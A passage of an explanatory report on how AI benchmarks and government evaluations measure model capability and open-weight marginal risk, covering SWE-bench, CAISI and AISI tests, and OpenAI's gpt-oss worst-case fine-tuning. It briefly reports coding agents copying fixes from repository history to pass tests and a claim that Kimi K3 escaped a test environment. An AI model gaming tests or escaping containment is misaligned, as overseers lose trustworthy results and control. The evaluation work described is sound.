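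In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well designers of language model benchmarks ensure that their tests measure the intended ability. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowing them to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with an AI model and to 445 through human review. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the ability it was meant to test, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from its results.

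Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks solely from data that was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was moderate. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are common in the results tables published at model launches.

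Bean and colleagues recommend that designers precisely define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend that designers report statistical uncertainty, analyse the models' errors, justify the link between the test and the ability, and prepare for contamination, for example by holding back some tasks.

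The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are realistic but not very representative. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half come from Django, and half the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Bug fixes account for 87% of the tasks, and reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% in under an hour. Brand and Denain therefore thought that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence of one particular ability, fixing small and medium problems in Python projects. Buyers who treat the score as a measure of "coding ability" expect far more, such as designing new software or understanding vague requests.

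Newer tests give further reason to doubt that "coding ability" is a single quantity. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares eight models on five coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol scores highest of the eight on ProgramBench, where models write whole programs, and lowest on SWE-Atlas QA, where they answer questions about existing code.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents can also pass the tests without solving the problem. A repository normally includes a record of its past changes, and if testers leave later changes in that record, an agent can find the programmers' fix and copy it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models did this on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI, and that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings.

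Unlike contamination, finding the answer during the test is something that even a new task doesn't prevent. Testers have to remove the answer from the environment or read records of what the agent did. Some now separate successes that used the intended method from those that didn't. Cognition's 27.3% on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, includes only successes that used the intended weakness.

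Brand and Denain warn that even a model's ordinary solutions may pass while introducing bugs that the tests do not cover, so scores may overstate how often the code is correct.

### One model, several harnesses

Wu and colleagues list the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. Six of them used Claude 4 Sonnet in different harnesses. The table shows three of these six entries, with the results of other models in the same harnesses.

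| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude 4 Sonnet | Tasks solved by another model |
|---|---|---|
| EPAM | 384 of 500 (76.8%) | – |
| Tools | 362 of 500 (72.4%) | Claude 4 Opus: 366 (73.2%) |
| OpenHands | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | GPT-5: 359 (71.8%) |

Sonnet solved 32 more tasks in EPAM's harness than in OpenHands. Replacing Sonnet with Opus, Anthropic's larger model, in EPAM's harness added four more. GPT-5 beat Sonnet when both ran in OpenHands, but a company that compared GPT-5 in OpenHands with Sonnet in EPAM's harness would conclude that Sonnet was better.

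Larger gaps occur when a model can't use the tools it is given. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 in Epoch AI's harness, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% in a different one. Step limits also affect scores. In July 2026 Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* raised its limit from 250 steps to 500 to give newer models more room to explore. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent made the same repair to a Django bug in 37 actions in the original code and 217 in the rewritten version, so a limit of 200 would have made the second attempt fail.

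SWE-bench has a separate ranking, "Bash Only", in which every model runs in the same simple harness. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores may underestimate the most a model can do, because some models would do better with other tools.

### Replacing the benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the benchmark guards against contamination by using public code under licences that discourage companies from training on it, and private code from start-ups. At launch, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks. The Decoder reports that the top score reached 80.3% within eight months, and that an OpenAI audit in July 2026 found about 30% of the tasks faulty. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI then retracted its recommendation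 in the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some launch tables no longer include SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's table of 24 November 2026 omits it. Anthropic kept it for Claude Opus 4.7, but according to *SWE Atlas*, its headline figures exclude tasks that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists the test but labels it "Flawed".

Researchers also continue to use SWE-bench Verified. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, found that its results were no stronger for better-known projects, where memorisation is more likely. But it notes that all the projects are popular and may share some contamination. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

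### Effects on the three arguments

Memorised answers weaken the merit argument most for buyers with private code, because a model can't have memorised repairs to code it has never seen. Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, but this does not reliably offset the inflation from memorised answers. A model that has memorised what a faulty test expects gains an advantage over one that solves the problem properly, so the ranking can also be wrong.

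In the no-added-risk argument, memorised answers can make the comparison model look too strong, as Maverick's Arena rating did. Suppose an existing open-weight model scores 75%, with ten of those points coming from memorised answers, and a new model scores 75% with no memorised answers. The new model solves more unfamiliar problems, but their equal scores don't show this. Saturation can also hide a difference, since two models that both score 93% may differ greatly on harder work. The harness can hide one too, if the developer tests the existing model with better tools than the new model.

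In the danger argument, a score that is too low is the more serious mistake. Faulty tests, a poor harness or a tight step limit can keep a model below a capability threshold it would otherwise cross. Contamination can push a weaker model over the threshold, which may delay a useful release but doesn't expose anyone to the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

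## DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3: developers' scores against government tests

A developer that compares its own model with rivals chooses the tests, the harness and the rivals. Government testers choose these themselves, and in 2026 their results for two leading Chinese open-weight models were much less favourable than the developers' own. DeepSeek published a preview of V4 Pro in April, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated both, working with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on K3.

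### Two sets of scores for V4 Pro

DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with three closed models from February and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 Pro scored highest in competitive programming, roughly tied on SWE-bench Verified and came last of the four on Humanity's Last Exam. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, put the model's lag in reasoning at three to six months, longer than the roughly two months a reader could infer from these scores.

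CAISI (2026) estimated the overall lag at about eight months. It ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Opus 4.6 appears in both sets of results, so it can serve as a common reference.

| Test | Who ran it | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
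| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | DeepSeek | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSeek | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | DeepSeek | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | CAISI | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | CAISI | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 46% | 32% |
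| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | CAISI | 63% | 46% |

CAISI's GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro agrees with DeepSeek's, which CAISI reproduced to make sure it had set the model up correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro's score dropped by more than six points in CAISI's harness, and Opus 4.6's dropped by about two. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests, including all three in mathematics.

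The low overall rating therefore comes mainly from three tests that DeepSeek had not reported, on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. PortBench is a held-out test, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so DeepSeek had little or no chance to train on either. The hacking score is less certain, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

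### Turning test results into one rating

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θ, task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

P(*i* solves *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ_j − θ_i))

This is the formula behind the Chatbot Arena ratings, with a task in place of the opposing model, and CAISI fits it to the results in the same way. Because the ratings account for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models tested on different benchmarks, including older models tested on older ones.

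CAISI then scales the ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. V4 Pro is rated 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April 2026, is rated 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as V4 Pro's.

The effect on the success rate depends on the task's difficulty. On a task with a difficulty of 800, which equals V4 Pro's rating, V4 Pro should succeed half the time (odds of 1 to 1) and GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time (odds of 14 to 1).

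| Difficulty of the task | V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1,260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 800 | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 1,260 | 7% | 18% | 50% |

The large difference in ability barely shows in scores on easy tasks. CAISI's mathematics tests were close to saturation, with every model scoring at least 90% on all of them.

The ratings have margins of error, and V4 Pro's is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 was rated about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 the following April, the best US models gained about 55 points a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the margin does not account for the choice of tests. The method gives each model a single ability rating, although V4 Pro was as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at hacking. A different mix of subjects would therefore change V4 Pro's rating and the estimate of how many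 months it is behind the best US models.

### The objection to CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It points out that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI's choice of tests gives some grounds for suspicion. CAISI built two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI also gave each field equal weight, so the one test of abstract reasoning counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

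CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out selective reporting of the kind Meta practised with Llama 4, but it does not prove that the tests fairly represent what people use models for. Epoch AI provides independent support for CAISI's finding, noting evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise public scores.

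The same pattern appeared with another developer. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 42% of PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI doesn't seem to have put the model at a disadvantage. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and, for the mathematics tests, a special prompt that Z.ai provided. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower.

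The GLM-5.2 report is also a reason to treat "eight months" as a rough figure. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests given to both, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the other, the hacking challenges. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. Part of the difference probably comes from a change in the tests, since the GLM-5.2 report has no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

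CAISI's rating also applies only to the April preview. The version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released later scored 10.6 points higher than the preview on Surge AI's index of office work.

Even an eight-month lag does not necessarily defeat the merit argument, because buyers also care about price. CAISI found only one US model of similar ability and cost, GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare the two.

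### Moonshot's table for Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company acknowledged that the model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the detailed results in the model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, look close to theirs.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
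| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (coding) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's own coding test) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

Among these three models, K3 scored highest on two of the nine coding tests in the full table, Fable 5 on five and Sol on two. Moonshot ran K3 mostly in Kimi Code, its own harness, and took many of the rivals' scores from other companies and public leaderboards. The choice of harness seems to have made little difference, at least where Moonshot published results for two. K3 scored 67.5 on the DeepSWE test with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simpler harness, and it did slightly better on Moonshot's own test with Anthropic's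 harness.

Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort throughout. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that this typically takes many more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than Fable 5 or Sol use in similar tests. Two models with the same score may therefore differ considerably in speed and cost.

The rivals' safeguards lowered some of their scores. On SWE-Marathon, which Moonshot had adjusted for its chips, Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, apparently to a less capable model, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have hurt its result. On Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks. If Moonshot counted these as failures, Sol's 64.8 corresponds to about 74 on the tasks it attempted, slightly above K3's score for the whole test. The lower figure understates Sol's ability, but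 it is more useful to a company that needs help with security work, because that company will run into the same refusals.

### The joint cyber assessment

Four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap in one dangerous ability. They tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can.

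K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and making the program crash, so these scores are not percentages of successful attacks. The most serious achievement is arbitrary code execution, which allows an attacker to run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the top US models did so on an average of 20.

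The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once, compared with six and seven times in ten attempts for the two most capable US models.

One success in ten is an imprecise measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even at a true rate of 10%, someone who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network.

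Several features of the assessment limit what it can show:

- The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run. Estimates for other models use more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity.
- Each attempt at the network attack had a limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money could let the model continue.
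- Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, was probably light. AISI made no special effort of this kind with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it planned to test K3 on the same basis.
- The institutes switched off the safeguards that surround the US models. The public versions have them.

The token limit and light elicitation may make K3 look weaker than it is. Switching off the US models' safeguards gives a fairer comparison of ability, but it exaggerates the gap in what a criminal could use, because a criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The test environment must also keep the model from escaping. The congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to the US Commerce Department that K3 escaped from a test environment in August.

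Kimi K3's training data may explain why it is close to its rivals in general coding but far behind in attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so answers to them would be rare in the training data. This fits the results, but it is a conjecture because Moonshot has not published the data. Whatever the cause, K3's general scores did little to predict its weakness at building attacks, so they can't replace tests of dangerous abilities.

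Independent tests can also supply results that developers leave out. None of the 45 benchmarks in Moonshot's table measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and Z.ai reported no refusal results for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. CAISI also found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. It regards these figures as a lower limit on misuse because it tested only what people could get from the model by prompting it.

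### How researchers count the months

The months-behind gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Researchers measure it by finding the earlier closed models that performed about as well as the best open-weight model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the gap was 131 days, or about four months. In simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a gap of 204 days, or nearly seven months.

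AISI therefore reported a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It gave the longer figure less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because a step required more hacking skill or because the model could not keep a long plan going.

The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI used a composite of many benchmarks and calculated the gap between open and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly redrew the benchmark scores many times and recalculated every model's rating each time. The average gap was four months when Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average was six months when the open model had to have the higher estimated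 rating.

The two rules can give different results for Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 with a rating of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule K2.6 had not caught up. But K2.6's margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the more lenient rule could count the two models as level.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. After an open-weight release, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If a new model starts three months behind and remains the best open model for four months, the gap rises from three months to seven and averages five. An estimate of the gap on release day will therefore be lower than the average over the whole period.

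Other estimates use different measures of ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, calculated a gap of 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

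| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including held-out tests | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 3 |

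The estimates of eight months in May and three in December come from different tests and methods, so the fall does not show that open models were catching up. CAISI also compared Chinese models with American ones, rather than open models with closed ones. The two cyber estimates cover more similar subjects and give no sign that the gap narrowed between July and October. All the estimates could be too low because closed developers keep some of their best models private, and Epoch AI can only rate models with enough public scores.

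### Months and marginal risk

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster, so the lag alone does not show how much less an open model can do. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57% as long. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

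The gap also depends on people being able to run the best open model. Mozilla's estimate compares models that companies host for their customers. K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running models needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors to run K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 points below. For a criminal who has neither that equipment nor a hosting company willing to serve them, the practical gap is longer than four months.

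A developer who argues that a release adds no risk needs to compare the new model with the best one that people can already download. K3 trailed the US models by a wide margin but was well ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

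The eight-point lead on ExploitBench is somewhat uncertain, because GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. But the network attack also suggests that K3 was ahead of earlier open models, since the models that UK AISI and CAISI list as having completed it before K3 were all closed. Publishing K3's weights therefore probably added some risk, even though the model was months behind the leading closed models.

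AISI values the gap mainly because it gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. That time is useful only if the fixes reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

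## gpt-oss: opening a model because rivals score about the same

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no way to establish whether a rival's model was as dangerous as its own. This time OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and compared the result with open-weight models that were already available. It concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

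### Six steps for judging marginal risk

By then researchers broadly agreed on how to frame such a decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out a method for doing this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

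1. Identify the threat: the specific misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could do without open models, for example with web search or a closed model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or the checks that some companies make before they sell synthetic DNA.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, meaning how much more harm attackers could do with an open model, given those alternatives and defences.
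5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Fraudulent email shows why the order matters. An open model may write more convincing messages than the fraudster could, but if spam filters catch most of them based on the sender, better writing adds few victims. A test of writing ability would not measure the effect of those filters.

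A benchmark comparison provides only part of the evidence the fourth step requires. The second, third and fifth steps require evidence about attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

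OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the release. The first, about absolute risk, is whether hostile users could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

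Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the experiments in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. These refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker can modify.

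OpenAI therefore used worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further before release to estimate what a hostile user could turn it into. Tse and colleagues now consider this step necessary for any open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower limit on what a modified model can do.

The attacker in OpenAI's study has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. Although the High threshold concerns novices, a skilled attacker is relevant if novices can use the version that attacker has modified. Wallace and colleagues also use the attacker's advantages to estimate the upper limit of the help a novice could get.

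OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it when it did, which brought its refusals close to 0% without harming its general abilities. It then trained one version in biology, using expert material and practice at searching the web, and another in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. OpenAI left out a third category in its policy, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

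For comparison, OpenAI chose three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used its own closed model o3, which it had judged below High in both fields. For the biology tests, it ran a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

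### The biology results

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people outside the field rarely have. The long-form test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has 108 questions in which the model must find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its 52 questions come from unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves.

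| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before the extra training | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b after the extra training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
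| OpenAI o3 without refusals | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Human experts | 80% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The human figures were calculated in different ways. The 80% is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, while the 36.4% is the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with doctorates, or roughly the third-best score.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to open-weight risk, as the first row shows. Before the extra training, gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5%, and the specialised training and web search added another nine points. On the tacit knowledge test, nearly all the improvement came with web search. An attacker with far less money than the one OpenAI imagined could therefore have obtained much of the gain.

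Among the open-weight rivals, Kimi K2 scored about the same as the fine-tuned model on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA. DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher on the long-form questions, but the differences were within the margin of error. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model scored more than seven points above the best rival, a difference Wallace and colleagues report as statistically significant.

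Sources disagree on whether the fine-tuned model beat o3 on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point higher, but their plotted scores put it 1.2 points lower. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also puts it 1.2 points lower, and the model card ranks o3 first. Either difference is too small to affect the argument.

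SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

The two newer models arrived during OpenAI's assessment and changed its baseline. OpenAI had mainly been comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek, and it says the newer models raised the level of open models enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance it. The scores only partly support this. Kimi K2 cut the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's lead on tacit knowledge from seven points to one, but both newer models scored lower than DeepSeek on the two tests of laboratory procedures, so they did not reduce gpt-oss's lead there.

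### The cyber results

The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Its improvement was within the margin of error, and it finished three points below o3. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help.

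The training methods that had worked in biology were of little use for the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web search helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from mistakes that would hurt any long task, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an attacker who made that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

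These results help assess absolute risk. On the cyber tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, which people could not download, so the comparison cannot show that attackers already had an equivalent open model. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks, which suggests that all of them are weak at that task but cannot show how they rank.

So OpenAI made the full no-added-risk argument only for biology. For cybersecurity, it relied on the model being too weak to reach High. That is a stronger reason as long as it is true, but it may not stay true of open models for long. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, though on a different network.

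### Why a statistical tie does not prove equality

OpenAI described several of the biology scores as "within noise" of each other. The models may still differ in capability, because a small test will often miss a real difference.

Suppose two models each answer *n* questions and get about half of them right. If their results are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

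√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/*n*)

With the 52 questions in TroubleshootingBench, the standard error of the difference between two models that score about 50% is 9.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way. Two models could both score 50% even though one is really 10 or 15 points better. Smaller tests are also more likely to show "no significant difference", whatever the models are like.

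To support a claim of no added risk, a developer has to reverse the burden of proof. It first chooses the largest gain it would regard as harmless, say five points, and then collects enough data to rule out anything larger. Statisticians use this approach to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an old one. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is five points better, and wants an 80% chance of clearing one that is exactly equal, it needs

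*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.05² ≈ 1,240

questions for each model. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% chances.

The developer needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and it compares their answers question by question. Some questions are easy for both models and others are too hard for both. Neither kind shows which model is better, and pairing the answers removes this shared variation. If the models are equally good overall and *d* is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, the standard error of the difference in their scores falls to √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions.

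| Questions that only one model gets right | 95% margin with 52 questions | Questions needed to rule out a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated results) | ±19 points | about 1,240 |
| 30% | ±15 points | about 740 |
| 20% | ±12 points | about 500 |
| 10% | ±9 points | about 250 |

Comparing even two models that almost always succeed and fail on the same questions would take about five times as many questions as TroubleshootingBench has. Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out luck in the models' answers, but it does not make up for having few questions, since 52 procedures cover only a small part of laboratory work.

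The same arithmetic applies to gpt-oss's leads. Scores on TroubleshootingBench were nearer 20% than 50%, which narrows the unpaired margin to about 16 points. The seven-point lead over DeepSeek could therefore reflect anything from a nine-point deficit to a 23-point advantage. OpenAI may still be right to call the lead significant if it paired the results or repeated the questions, but such a calculation may not show how the models would compare on new questions. For the cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling the attempts at each challenge, which measures only how much the scores would vary on the same challenges.

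The choice of five points is also arbitrary. Nobody knows how many more people could make a biological weapon if a model's score on ProtocolQA rose from 24% to 29%. The calculation can show that a gain in score is small, but a developer needs some other reason to believe that the added danger is small too.

### How well the comparison supports the release

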